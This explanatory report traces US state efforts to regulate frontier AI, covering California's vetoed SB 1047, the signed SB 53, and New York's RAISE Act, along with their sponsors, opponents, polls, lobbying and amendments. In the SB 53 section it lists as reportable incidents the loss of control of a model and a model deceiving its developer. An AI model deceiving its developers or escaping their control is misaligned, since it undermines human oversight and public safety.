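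Opponents later accused Wiener of writing the bill in private with one side of the debate. He told the *Scaling Laws* hosts that he had texted the outline to investors and technology executives, including people he expected to dislike it, and that "you could hear a pin drop." He also sent the full draft to people who later opposed the bill. Some did not reply, he said, and others called it reasonable.

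### How the Center for AI Safety Action Fund became a sponsor

The Center for AI Safety set up its Action Fund in July 2023, two months before the outline appeared. Calvin, who worked there, told Ball's publication that the center had been "getting lots of inquiries from policymakers," including Wiener, and wanted an organization that could do more direct policy work. Wiener was therefore in touch with the center before he published the outline.

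Calvin told 80,000 Hours that the drafting came later. After the outline came out, he said, Wiener looked for organizations that could help turn it into detailed legislation, and approached the fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action. Ball says the Center for AI Safety drafted the bill "in all but name." Calvin says Wiener was deep in the details and insisted on understanding the groups' approach. These accounts differ more in tone than in substance, since sponsors in California are expected to supply text.

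Astral Codex Ten credits Economic Security California Action with the idea of CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and start-ups, and suggests that someone struck a deal to combine the group's proposals with those of the safety groups. But CalCompute was already in the September outline, and Wiener's office said CalCompute built on a Stanford proposal. Either the group was advising Wiener earlier than Calvin's account implies, or the blog's sources misremembered the order of events.

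Wiener introduced the full bill, SB 1047, in February 2024. It required developers of the largest models to take precautions against mass harm and let the state attorney general sue those that did not. Calvin said the bill was meant to pick up where Biden's order left off. It borrowed the order's threshold of 10^26 operations and added legal consequences that the order lacked. Calvin also thought a statute would last longer than an order, which a new president or a court could undo, and Trump did undo Biden's order within months.

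### Why the advocates chose a state

Wiener cited federal inaction from the start. "In an ideal world we would have a strong federal AI regulatory scheme," he told TIME the day before he published the outline, adding that California had often acted when Washington was too slow. *Senator Wiener Introduces Legislation to Ensure Safe Development of Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Systems*, his office's February 2024 announcement of SB 1047, called Congress "paralyzed" and said the future of Biden's order was in doubt. Calvin, who had spent a year working in the US Senate, also preferred a federal law but did not expect one soon, citing the data privacy law that Congress had still not passed.

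Calvin also had a practical reason. In his experience, states offered "a lot more opportunity to move policy" than Washington did. Much of that opportunity came from one-party control, which critics and journalists mentioned more readily than advocates did. TIME noted that Democrats had a supermajority in both houses of the California legislature, so a bill could pass without any Republican votes. Ball saw this as a defect. He thought Washington's competing interests had forced safety advocates to answer their critics, while Sacramento let Wiener rely on a small group that already agreed with him.

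The advocates gave different reasons for thinking that California had leverage. Wiener told TIME that so much AI development happened there that its rules would have a global impact. Geoffrey Hinton, an AI pioneer who backed the bill, called the state "a natural place for that to start." Calvin thought the size of California's market mattered more than the companies being based there, which he considered important mainly for protecting whistleblowers. He expected New York, Texas or Florida to have similar leverage over any company that wanted customers there. If he was right, advocates who lost in one state could try again in another.

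Some supporters also hoped that a state law would push Congress to act. The Los Angeles Times editorial argued that SB 1047 could serve as a backstop while pressuring Washington to set national standards that might replace it. Calvin said that Congress could override the bill with a uniform standard, which "would be great." *All Eyes on Sacramento* (Kohler 2024) reports that Wiener would also have welcomed strong federal legislation that preempted his bill. Both men had in mind a federal law at least as strong as the state one, unlike the weak standard that replaced Vermont's food labels in 2016.

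The 80,000 Hours interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, asked Calvin whether the fight might use up limited political capital on a bill that could look badly designed within a year. He said he was uncertain, but thought political strength was more "like a muscle that you build." The campaign had found allies the safety groups had not expected, such as the service workers' union SEIU, and he thought they would still be there for the next bill. As an example of persistence, he cited a Wiener bill on car break-ins that took at least three attempts to pass. He also conceded that the opposition had been building its own strength and coalitions, so his argument depends on which side gained more from the fight.

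### The case for leaving it to Washington

OpenAI told Wiener's office that serious AI risks were national security issues, which the federal government should regulate. The federal government employs the country's weapons scientists and intelligence analysts, who have access to classified information about who might use a model to build a weapon, and no state has an equivalent. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, objected more broadly that the science of AI safety was too undeveloped to support any legal requirements. Nancy Pelosi also opposed the bill. By Calvin's account, she thought it was too early to write rules into law and that the federal government, which already had work under way, should write them.

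The advocates partly accepted the objection that the state lacked expertise. Wiener told TIME that no California agency could implement such a law "tomorrow." Anthropic doubted that the state could find the money and technical talent for a new AI regulator, and Calvin thought the company had a fair point. The objection is strong against a state office that would judge for itself whether a model could help someone make a weapon, but weaker against requiring companies to test their own models and publish their plans, particularly as Calvin expected the bill to draw on standards from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency.

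The other main argument was for uniform rules. By February 2024 the software industry group BSA had counted more than 400 AI bills in 44 states, about 30 of them in California. Hany Farid, a Berkeley professor who studies digital forensics, told KQED that it made little sense for individual states to regulate AI, though he thought state action might press Congress to prevent a chaotic mix of rules. Grace Gedye of Consumer Reports agreed that the country could not have a patchwork of state laws, but warned that Congress might take 10 or 20 years to act.

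Even the Center for AI Policy, which existed to lobby Congress, supported state action. In its *Letter to the Editors of the Financial Times Re* (2024), written after the veto of SB 1047, the group accepted that federal rules would be better but argued that states could not wait for a Congress "bogged down in election-year politicking." OpenAI's position would have been more persuasive if Congress had been close to passing a safety law, but when the company spoke out against the bill in August 2024, the most advanced federal proposals had only just cleared a committee.

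### Whether the advocates left Washington

Advocates first turned to the states before federal efforts had stalled. Wiener published his outline on the day of Schumer's first Insight Forum, five days after the Blumenthal-Hawley framework and almost seven weeks before Biden's order. He introduced SB 1047 three months before the Senate roadmap. It is more accurate to say that the later fight followed a federal stall. By June 2024, Axios' *California's AI safety squeeze* (2024) described the states as taking the lead from "a deadlocked Congress."

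The advocates also stayed in Washington. The Action Fund's federal lobbying registration took effect on September 11, 2023, two days before Wiener published the outline, and Cause IQ lists both federal and state policy among the fund's purposes. A year later, while SB 1047 awaited the governor's decision, Varun Krovi, the fund's head of government relations, described his work with members of Congress in the ABC News article *The AI industry uses a light lobbying touch to educate Congress*. The fund was asking for votes in Sacramento, but Krovi said its work in Congress built trust because the lobbyists were not asking members to support or oppose a particular bill.

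The Center for AI Policy also hired outside lobbyists. ProPublica's *Lobbying by Center for Artificial Intelligence Policy* lists a team that included a former chief of staff to two Republican congressmen and a former legal fellow with a Senate Democratic committee. The lobbyists filed two quarterly reports on lobbying the House before the engagement ended.

Federal lobbying records do not cover state work, so they cannot show how a group divided its time between Congress and a statehouse. That division seems to have mattered, because the Action Fund spent far less than the large technology companies. It spent $139,139 in all of 2023, while Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent $55.5 million on federal lobbying in the first nine months of that year, according to Raw Story. The companies' total covered every issue they lobbied on, not only AI. According to the same report, the Brennan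 Center for Justice, a policy institute, counted at least 48 bills to regulate AI introduced in Congress in 2023. Neither chamber had voted on any of them when the report was published.

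## 2024: California's SB 1047 and its veto

Both houses of the California legislature passed SB 1047 in the last days of August 2024, something Congress had not managed, as Kohler and Klaus (2024) pointed out. The safety groups had written a demanding bill and won a majority for it against opposition from most of the industry, but Governor Newsom vetoed it on September 29, a day before his deadline.

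### What the bill required

The final version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations at a cost of more than $100 million. A company that fine-tuned someone else's covered model, meaning it trained the model further, would have become responsible for the result if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million. From 2027 a state agency would have updated the computing thresholds every year, but the cost thresholds would have changed only with inflation.

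The bill aimed to prevent "critical harm," which included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It also included mass casualties, or at least $500 million in damage, from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure or from a model that acted with little human oversight and did something that would be a serious crime if a person did it. The bill excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

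Under the bill, a developer had to protect a covered model against theft and misuse, build the ability to shut it down promptly, and write a safety and security protocol, all before training began. The protocol, an early version of the safety frameworks in later laws, had to explain how the developer would test for critical harm and when it would shut the model down, in enough detail for an outsider to tell whether the developer had followed the protocol. The developer had to publish a redacted copy and show the attorney general the full version on request.

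Before release, the developer would have had to assess whether the model could cause critical harm, keep test records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to add safeguards. If an unreasonable risk remained, the company could not have released the model or put it to ordinary use. SB 1047 therefore went beyond disclosure, since a company that published an honest account of a model's dangers could still have violated the bill by releasing it.

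The bill would have required each developer to undergo an outside compliance audit every year from 2026 and publish a redacted version of the report. A senior executive would have had to sign an annual statement of compliance, and the company would have had to report safety incidents, such as the theft of a model, to the attorney general within 72 hours.

The attorney general could sue for damages or ask a court to order a company to comply. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, and 30% for later violations. For a model trained with $100 million of computing power, the maximums were $10 million and $30 million, ten times those in the Illinois law of 2026. In deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court could compare its protocol with those of companies with similarly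 powerful models, which gave each company a reason to match its rivals' precautions.

SB 1047 would have barred companies from silencing or punishing employees who took safety concerns to the attorney general or the state labor commissioner. The protection would have extended to contractors and unpaid advisers and covered dangers from any AI model, including those below the bill's thresholds. In an account published by The Markup (2024), former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo said the bill would have prevented a safety violation he saw in 2022, or led an employee to report it promptly. He said Microsoft had released an early OpenAI model to a few thousand users in India without approval.

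The bill also required companies that rent out large computing clusters to check the identity of customers who bought enough capacity to train a covered model. Its plan for CalCompute, a public computing cluster, was more modest than supporters often implied. A group of 14 people would have designed the cluster and reported to the legislature by 2026, but only if a later state budget funded the work.

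### What the August amendments removed

Legislators amended the bill on August 19 and 22, in the weeks before the final votes, according to LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024). The main changes Kohler describes all reduced the risk that a company would face penalties or direct supervision before anything had gone wrong.

| Subject | Earlier version | As passed |
|---|---|---|
| Standard for developers | "Reasonable assurance" of safety | Reasonable care |
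| False statements of compliance | Criminal penalties for perjury | No criminal penalties for perjury |
| Oversight | A new state division to issue guidance and receive companies' certifications | Enforcement by the attorney general, with a nine-member board to approve regulations |
| Penalties before any harm | Broader power to sue | Large penalties only after harm or with an imminent threat |

Reasonable care, the ordinary test in negligence law, requires a company to take the precautions that a sensible company would take. Reasonable assurance could have required more, because even a careful company might be unable to assure anyone that a new kind of model was safe.

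Some advocates thought the amendments had weakened the bill, but the concessions helped win over Anthropic, a major developer that had asked for changes. AIPI's *Californians Support Strong Version of SB1047, Disagree With Anthropic’s Proposed Changes* had counted it among the companies lobbying against the bill. After legislators adopted some of its suggestions, Anthropic announced measured support. It argued that serious misuse of AI might be possible within one to three years, and doubted that the market or Congress would address the danger in time. OpenAI, Google and Meta remained opposed.

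### Who supported the bill and who fought it

The bill's supporters had little else in common. After the veto, its sponsors, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, issued a joint statement, *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), which counts more than 120 employees of frontier AI companies, several large unions and the National Organization for Women among the supporters. Elon Musk praised the bill although his company xAI was building large models. Dan Hendrycks, who founded the Center for AI Safety, also advised xAI on safety, and Astral Codex Ten gives him much of the credit for Musk's endorsement. Musk's support made it harder to describe the bill as an attack on technology by Democrats.

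The actors' union SAG-AFTRA had a different motive. Its letter to Newsom focused on studios copying performers' voices and taking their work, which SB 1047 did not address. A later open letter from artists did discuss the larger risks. Dean Ball complained that some of the actors Encode recruited dismissed the idea of an AI catastrophe altogether, and he warned the safety groups against becoming another left-wing cause.

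OpenAI, Google and Meta argued that lawmakers should regulate harmful uses of AI rather than the way companies develop it. Lovely (2024), in *California's AI Safety Bill Is a Mask-Off Moment for the Industry*, accused AI executives of calling for regulation until someone tried to regulate them. OpenAI is an obvious target for that criticism because Sam Altman called for regulation in his 2023 testimony. However, he had asked for a federal agency, and OpenAI could prefer a federal rule to a state one without contradicting itself.

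Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm with many AI investments, ran the most combative campaign against the bill. One of the firm's main concerns was open models, which a developer publishes for anyone to download and modify. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had founded an AI start-up backed by the firm, argued that nobody would build on a model that its developer might have to shut down. The final text largely met this objection by limiting the shutdown requirement to models the developer controlled.

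Another objection, that the bill put a heavier burden on developers of open models, survived the amendments. The bill required a developer to guard against dangerous modified copies of its model, including copies that someone else had fine-tuned for less than $10 million. A company that sells access to a model on its own servers can watch for misuse and cut off a customer, but a company that publishes a model for download can't. Yoshua Bengio, an AI pioneer who backed the bill, accepted that open models have benefits but thought they also create risks of irreversible harm. If he was right, the extra burden on open developers reflected a real difference in risk.

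Eight technology and business groups asked Newsom for a veto on the day of the Assembly vote, according to Chamber of Progress' *Tech Coalition Urges Newsom to Veto AI Bill* (2024). The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, conceded that some of the measures looked reasonable but objected to a "chillingly vague enforcement regime" (quoted in Chamber of Progress' *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA*). The complaint had some basis, because developers would have relied partly on state guidance to learn what reasonable care required, and that guidance was not due until 2027.

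Nancy Pelosi and eight other House Democrats from California also came out against the bill. The American Prospect examined the largest career donors to three of these opponents and found that $4.2 million, nearly half of what those donors had given, came from AI companies, AI investors and software companies whose trade groups opposed the bill. The total included gifts from the companies' employees, many of whom presumably live in or near the members' districts. It shows that the industry was an important constituency for these members, but not that donations decided their position.

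### Encode's answer to the House Democrats

The eight members had written to Newsom to ask for a veto, and Pelosi had made similar points in a statement. Sunny Gandhi, Encode's vice president of political affairs, replied in an open letter, *Setting the Record Straight*. He argued mainly that members who wanted a national rule should draft one rather than obstruct California while Washington did nothing. In response to the bill, its opponents did draft federal legislation, but their aim was to restrain states.

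Gandhi also disputed several of the letter's claims. The members had said that developers would have to follow federal testing guidance that did not yet exist. Gandhi answered that the bill contained no such requirement and that the National Institute of Standards and Technology had published guidance in July. The bill's text mostly supports him. Developers only had to consider federal guidance, although the state's rules for auditors had to be consistent with it.

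Critics objected that the science of testing was too immature, and he replied that leading companies had already promised the White House they would run such tests. This was a good answer to the claim that the duties were impossible, but a weaker one to the worry that a court might punish a company for misjudging a risk that nobody knew how to measure.

The members had also warned that AI companies might leave the state. Gandhi pointed out that moving their headquarters would not exempt them, because the bill applied to any company doing business in California. He agreed with the members that deepfakes and misinformation needed laws too, but saw no reason to choose between addressing present and future harms. He overstated what the bill did when he said it "creates" CalCompute, because it provided for a plan that depended on later funding.

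### The votes

The Senate first passed SB 1047 on May 21, 2024. The California State Assembly passed it 48 to 16 on August 28, according to the *Assembly Daily Journal* (2024), though Astral Codex Ten gives the vote as 49 to 15. Two Republicans voted for the bill, and seven Democrats joined nine Republicans against it. Thirteen members who had answered the roll call that morning did not vote.

The Senate approved the Assembly's changes the next day. Astral Codex Ten gives the vote as 29 to 9, and an encyclopedia entry, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, gives it as 30 to 9.

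### How wording changed the polls

Supporters and opponents of SB 1047 both told Newsom that the public agreed with them, and both had polls to support the claim. The results differed mainly because the poll questions described the bill very differently.

The national arm of one sponsor commissioned a YouGov survey, reported in Economic Security Project Action's *Registered Voter Omnibus* (2024). The question listed possible disasters and the bill's requirements that companies test for them and add reasonable safeguards, but it included no argument against the bill. *California Statewide Survey regarding AI* (Rosenblatt, 2024) summarizes a rival poll. The pollsters told voters that SB 1047 would create a new state agency, that it could fine "small startup companies" tens of millions of dollars for failing to carry out orders from bureaucrats, and that companies might leave the state. They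 gave no argument in favor. Few small start-ups could have spent $100 million to train a model, so hardly any would have faced the burden the question described.

The fairest poll was a collaboration between opponents in the debate. The Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute (AIPI), a think tank that campaigns for measures against catastrophic AI risk, agreed on the wording with Ball. Their question, according to AIPI's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll*, described the bill's duties, the new state board and the attorney general's power to sue, then gave each side's main argument.

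| Poll (2024) | People surveyed | Arguments in the question | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economic Security Project Action, September | 1,136 registered voters nationwide | Only in favor | 78% | 12% |
| AIPI and Ball, September | 1,018 likely California voters | Both sides | 62% | 25% |
| Rosenblatt, August | 1,005 likely California voters | Only against | 28% | 46% |

The second and third polls used online samples of similar size from the same population, about a month apart. Legislators amended the bill in between, but few voters can have followed the changes, so the wording of the poll questions probably explains most of the 34-point difference in support.

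Support in the joint poll also shrank as voters heard more about the opposition, though the bill kept its lead. When the pollsters set out each side's case at greater length, 54% agreed more with the supporters and 28% with the opponents. When they named prominent people on each side, the split was 48% to 33%.

The polls also produced different results on whether the states or Washington should act. Rosenblatt found that 51% thought safety policies belonged at the federal level and 25% at the state level. In the joint poll, 47% wanted California to take the lead if Congress did not act, and 34% wanted only federal regulation. These results are compatible, because many people could prefer a federal law and still want a state law until Congress passes one.

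After the veto, the sponsors claimed in a statement that 77% of California voters supported the bill, although the joint poll had found 62% two weeks earlier. Even 62% was a comfortable majority, but all these surveys measured reactions to a description that voters had just read, so they are little evidence of whether voters would hold a veto against a governor.

### Newsom's reasons

In his veto message, Newsom (2024) agreed with much of the case for the bill. He wrote that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and that safety protocols must be adopted. He also rejected OpenAI and Pelosi's argument that the subject belonged to the federal government. "A California-only approach may well be warranted," he wrote, especially if Congress did not act, provided it was based on evidence and science.

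Newsom's main objection was that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. He argued that smaller, specialized models might prove equally or more dangerous, and that a law that ignored them could give the public a false sense of security. The argument has some force, since a modest model trained on data about viruses might help a bioterrorist more than a much larger general one. The bill had another weakness, which its supporters rarely mentioned. The state agency could lower the computing threshold, but only the legislature could lower the $100 million cost threshold. If training became cheaper, models as capable as those the bill was written for could have fallen outside it.

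The bill's omission of small models was, however, a weak reason to veto it. Rejecting a law on large models because it omits small ones leaves both unregulated, and Newsom could have signed SB 1047 and asked for a second bill to cover small ones. Astral Codex Ten noted that opponents had mostly feared the bill would reach small developers, and that supporters had gladly promised it would not. The whistleblower provisions would also have helped officials learn about dangerous models of any size.

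Newsom also objected that the bill ignored whether a company used AI in a high-risk setting or for critical decisions, and imposed strict standards on "even the most basic functions" of a large system. The setting matters a great deal for risks such as biased hiring tools or medical errors, but much less when someone asks a general-purpose chatbot for help with a weapon, because that danger comes from what the model can do. The developer is usually the only company able to test for such capabilities before release.

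Wiener complained that the veto message faulted the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough. He said he would have welcomed the governor's input while legislators could still change the bill. A line-by-line reply on the blog thezvi described the requirements as mostly having a safety policy, disclosing it and following it. This understates the bill, which also required reasonable care and could have stopped a release.

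Many supporters thought Newsom's stated reasons were a pretext. Astral Codex Ten pointed to Ron Conway, a technology investor who had given $200,000 to help Newsom defeat a 2021 recall vote and had reportedly lobbied against SB 1047. The evidence is circumstantial. Newsom had signed more than a dozen bills on specific AI risks in the previous 30 days, so he was willing to accept some rules that technology companies disliked.

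On the day of the veto, Governor Gavin Newsom announced that Fei-Fei Li and other researchers would help the state develop safeguards for future legislation. According to Fortune (2024), Li's start-up had raised $230 million, and the bill's supporters resented his choice of Li because she had been a prominent opponent of the bill.

### What share prices could show

Opponents had predicted that SB 1047 would seriously damage the AI industry. Astral Codex Ten tested this by looking at share prices after the veto. Shares in Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet and Microsoft rose by about 0.5% on average, the same as the Nasdaq index. The day before the veto, a prediction market had given the bill a 33% chance of becoming law. If investors had expected the bill to hurt these companies, the argument goes, the veto should have lifted their shares by about a third of the expected loss. For comparison, the blog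 cited a 35% jump in Uber's share price after California voters exempted the company from a law on gig workers.

The test can rule out a very large effect on these four companies. If investors had expected the bill to cut the companies' value by 35%, the veto should have raised their shares by roughly 12%, an obvious move. An expected loss of 3% would have produced a rise of about 1%, which is easy to confuse with an ordinary day's trading. An expected loss of 1% would have moved the shares by only about 0.3%, though for a company worth $2 trillion that loss would be $20 billion.

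The comparison with the Nasdaq is also flawed, because Nvidia, Microsoft and Alphabet make up a large part of that index, so good news for all three would have lifted it too. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, which the bill would have affected most directly, were not publicly traded. Astral Codex Ten argued that any harm to start-ups would have shown up in the price of Nvidia, which sells them chips, but most of Nvidia's revenue came from much larger customers.

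The flat prices are therefore reasonable evidence that SB 1047 would not have devastated the large technology companies. They do not show that it would have been harmless to small companies or open models, and they are not evidence of whether it would have made anyone safer.

### A majority without a governor

Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house, which is 27 votes in the Senate (California State Senate, *Senate Supplemental File*, 2024) and 54 in the Assembly. The bill had passed the Senate with enough votes for an override but was six short in the Assembly. The last action listed in FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) shows consideration of the veto as pending.

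The one-party control that had helped draw advocates to Sacramento also gave great power to Governor Newsom, whose position stayed unknown until the end. Kohler reported in mid-September that he had still not taken a side. The sponsors' supporters made more than 4,000 calls to his office that month, but by then he could only sign or reject the text. Investors such as Conway had known him for years. Newsom could not run for a third term as governor, so he had little reason to fear California's voters, even with a solid majority supporting the bill in polls.

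Supporters disagreed with Ball about what to try next. He suggested splitting SB 1047 into smaller bills on audits, whistleblowers and transparency, and thought serious effort on any of them would produce something sensible. Astral Codex Ten doubted that this would win over the industry, since most of the large companies had ignored the concessions already in the bill. But a narrower bill did not need the whole industry's support if it could satisfy Newsom, who had put his objections in writing. Wiener said he would work with the governor's expert group in the next legislative session.

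## Late 2024 to December 2025: narrower bills become law in California and New York

On September 29, 2025, exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047, Governor Newsom signed SB 53, another bill by Senator Wiener. It was the first American law aimed at catastrophic risk from frontier models. It demands much less of companies than SB 1047, which would have barred them from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk. SB 53 requires companies to publish and follow their own safety rules, report certain accidents and not punish whistleblowers, but it lets them decide how safe a model has to be.

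Legislators elsewhere also moved from liability to disclosure. Phillips-Robins and Singer (2025), in *The State of State AI Law*, compared California's bill that July with New York's and one from a Republican in Michigan. All three required developers to publish safety plans and left out SB 1047's liability provisions. Only New York's restricted the release of models, and only Michigan's required yearly outside audits. MultiState, which tracks state legislation, counted only about a dozen AI safety bills among 1,102 bills on AI in 2025.

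### Newsom's expert group

The group that Newsom announced with his veto published a draft report in March 2025, revised it after public comments and issued the final version in June, according to the California Governor's Office (2025). Fei-Fei Li led the group with Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at the University of California, Berkeley.

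The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for legislators, quotes the group's reasoning at length. The experts argued that AI companies know the most about the dangers of their models, and pointed out that tobacco companies had hidden what they knew about lung cancer. They recommended mandatory incident reports from developers, voluntary reports from users, and protection for employees who warn of dangers even when no law has been broken. They also favored independent evaluation. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* observed that these ideas mostly resembled those in the bill Newsom had vetoed, but that the group's report did not seriously discuss liability.

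In July Wiener rewrote SB 53 around the report. Newsom had complained that SB 1047 lacked a basis in evidence, and using his own experts' advice made it hard for him to say the same of SB 53.

SB 53 did not resolve Newsom's other main objection, that SB 1047 did not cover small but dangerous models. The expert group had also warned against basing coverage on company size, because small firms such as the Chinese developer DeepSeek can build risky models. The final bill placed its heaviest duties on companies with more than $500 million in revenue, which trade groups criticized. Newsom signed it anyway, which suggests he cared less about small models than about what the bill required of large companies.

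### What SB 53 lost before the final vote

SB 53 still contained several of SB 1047's stricter features during the summer, but legislators removed most of them in amendments on September 5, about a week before the final vote. They dropped outside audits, which would have started in 2030, and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. They took contractors out of the whistleblower protections and raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million. Companies no longer had to publish risk assessments of models they used only internally, and some kinds of incident now counted only if they caused harm.

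The committee said the changes responded to opposition concerns, but it did not link each change to a company. The San Francisco Public Press, a nonprofit newspaper, asked for Wiener's correspondence with industry, but he did not reply and legislative officials declined to release it.

OpenAI (2025) made one of its requests publicly, asking Newsom in an August letter to have California treat developers as compliant with state requirements if they signed the European Union's code of practice for AI models or a safety agreement with a federal agency. OpenAI said that it already worked with the federal government on testing models for dangers to national security. According to Transformer, most frontier developers other than Meta had already signed the European code, which does not require them to publish their safety frameworks in full. Granting the request would therefore have excused those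 developers from publication, the main requirement SB 53 added.

Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, doubted OpenAI's motives because the company had never set out coherent principles for federal regulation. The final law makes a much smaller concession, letting California's Office of Emergency Services accept a federal incident-reporting rule in place of the state's own if the federal rule is at least substantially equivalent.

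Anthropic endorsed the bill. In a letter to legislators, the company said that federal rules would be better than a patchwork of state rules, but that AI progress would not wait for Washington. It also argued that without a law, rivals might feel growing pressure to cut back on safety work and disclosure. Anthropic already published the kinds of documents the bill required, so the law would require its competitors to do the same. The company spent $200,000 lobbying on the bill, according to the San Francisco Public Press.

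Encode, the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action remained SB 53's listed sponsors after the amendments. Nathan Calvin, whom OpenAI later subpoenaed over his work on the law, said of the industry's complaints that "some of these folks are just never going to be happy." In 2024 he had predicted that allies such as the service workers' union SEIU would support the next bill, and SEIU's California branch supported SB 53. Dean Ball, who had fought SB 1047, thought the new bill might be worth passing. The Senate gave final approval on September 13 by 29 votes to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025).

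### SB 53 as signed

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting later fine-tuning. These developers must publish basic facts about a new model, such as its intended uses, and report critical safety incidents. Large frontier developers must also publish a safety framework and follow it.

The framework must cover ten subjects, including how the company decides whether a model's abilities could be catastrophic, what safeguards it then applies, how it uses outside evaluators, how it protects unreleased models from theft, and how it manages risks from models in internal use. The company must also summarize its risk assessments when it releases a model. It may black out trade secrets and sensitive security details if it explains why.

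A developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to warn an appropriate authority if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law recognizes four kinds of incident:

- theft of, or tampering with, a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) that results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk
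- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model's deception of its developer, outside a test designed to provoke it, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

Only the last of these can require a report before anyone is harmed. If thieves copied a frontier model's weights and had not yet used them, the developer would not have to tell the state.

The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, or 0.2% of annual revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold. The penalty clause applies only to large developers, so the act sets no fine for a smaller one that fails to report an incident. The whistleblower rules protect employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents, and large developers must give them a way to raise concerns anonymously.

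Suppose tests show that a new model can give expert help to someone making a biological weapon. If the company's framework requires certain safeguards for such a model, releasing it without them violates the law. But the company may write a framework that requires very little, or weaken an existing one, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. An honest company that follows its own rules can therefore release the model, whereas SB 1047 would have let the attorney general argue that the risk was unreasonable.

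### New York passes a stricter bill

New York's legislature had gone further in June 2025, when it passed the RAISE Act, sponsored by Assembly Member Alex Bores and State Senator Andrew Gounardes. According to Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch*, Bores had sent leading AI companies two drafts before introducing the bill, and some of them offered substantial comments.

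The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) kept the central idea of SB 1047. It would have required large developers to put appropriate safeguards in place and barred them from deploying a model if doing so created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or at least $1 billion in damage. Deployment included a company's own use of a model, except to develop or test it. The attorney general could have sought up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one, even if no harm had occurred. The bill was stricter in this respect than the final SB 1047, which reserved its large penalties for actual harm or an imminent threat. The New York bill had no whistleblower protections or audits.

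Critics objected that words such as "appropriate" and "unreasonable" were vague and that the attorney general lacked the resources to enforce such a technical law. Salib (2025), in *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand Is Worth Many in the Bush*, replied that these complaints would count against almost any law. The bill left companies to choose their own safeguards, barred private lawsuits and covered only developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing. He argued that Congress would not offer anything better soon and that other states could copy a good text more easily than write incompatible ones. Other states instead converged on California's weaker text.

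### Governor Hochul's rewrite

New York governors can sign a bill on condition that legislators amend it afterward. In December, with days left to decide, Governor Kathy Hochul proposed replacing the entire text of the RAISE Act with that of SB 53. Lapowsky reported this in *New York's governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act into an SB 53 copycat*, citing two people who had seen the document, and Axios reported the same in *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025). Bores and Gounardes negotiated some provisions back before she signed on December 19.

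| Subject | Passed in June 2025 | Hochul's December proposal | Law as amended in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers with the heaviest duties | Over $100 million spent on computing | Over $500 million in annual revenue | Over $500 million in annual revenue |
| Releasing a model with unreasonable risk | Forbidden | Not forbidden | Not forbidden |
| Theft of a model's weights | Report if it shows increased risk | Report only after death or injury | Report only after death or injury |
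| Deadline for reporting | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Models trained on a larger model's output | Covered above $5 million in computing costs | No special rule | No special rule |
| Maximum fine | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

Hochul's stated reason was that the June bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity," according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). That fits the ban on unreasonable risk, but not the duty to report stolen weights, which was quite specific. Her rewrite also removed the rule on models trained from a larger model's output, which Lapowsky's sources said lawmakers had written with DeepSeek in mind.

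The industry had campaigned hard against the bill. The American Innovators Network, a group backed by Andreessen Horowitz, spent more than $300,000 opposing AI regulation in New York that year, according to Lapowsky. Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Spends Big on NY AI Regulation Lobbying* (2025) found that Alphabet and Meta had concentrated their spending on bills like the RAISE Act. Hochul raised money from both sides. Bores co-hosted a fundraiser that brought her campaign about $250,000. The head of the trade group Tech:NYC and Ron Conway, the investor who had reportedly lobbied against SB 1047, helped her raise money in San Francisco. Her spokesperson said donations had no effect on her decisions.

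Chris Lehane of OpenAI told Politico that the company had particular success in shaping both states' laws through their governors, who worried that an overly strict law could lose their states some of the gains from AI. Calvin agreed that OpenAI had pressed Hochul to align New York's bill with California's, and thought this weakened it. Newsom's spokesperson denied that any one company had determined the governor's decisions. Hochul seems to have cared more about matching California's law than about any single clause. According to Lapowsky's sources, Tech:NYC had preferred some of the RAISE Act's wording to SB 53's, yet Hochul proposed California's text almost unchanged. After the signing, Tech:NYC (2025) praised the alignment as a way to reduce the patchwork of state laws.

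Gounardes told the San Francisco Public Press that Hochul's office had insisted on California's approach and that he planned to seek stronger rules later. Legislators passed the promised amendments in March 2026, and the law takes effect on January 1, 2027.

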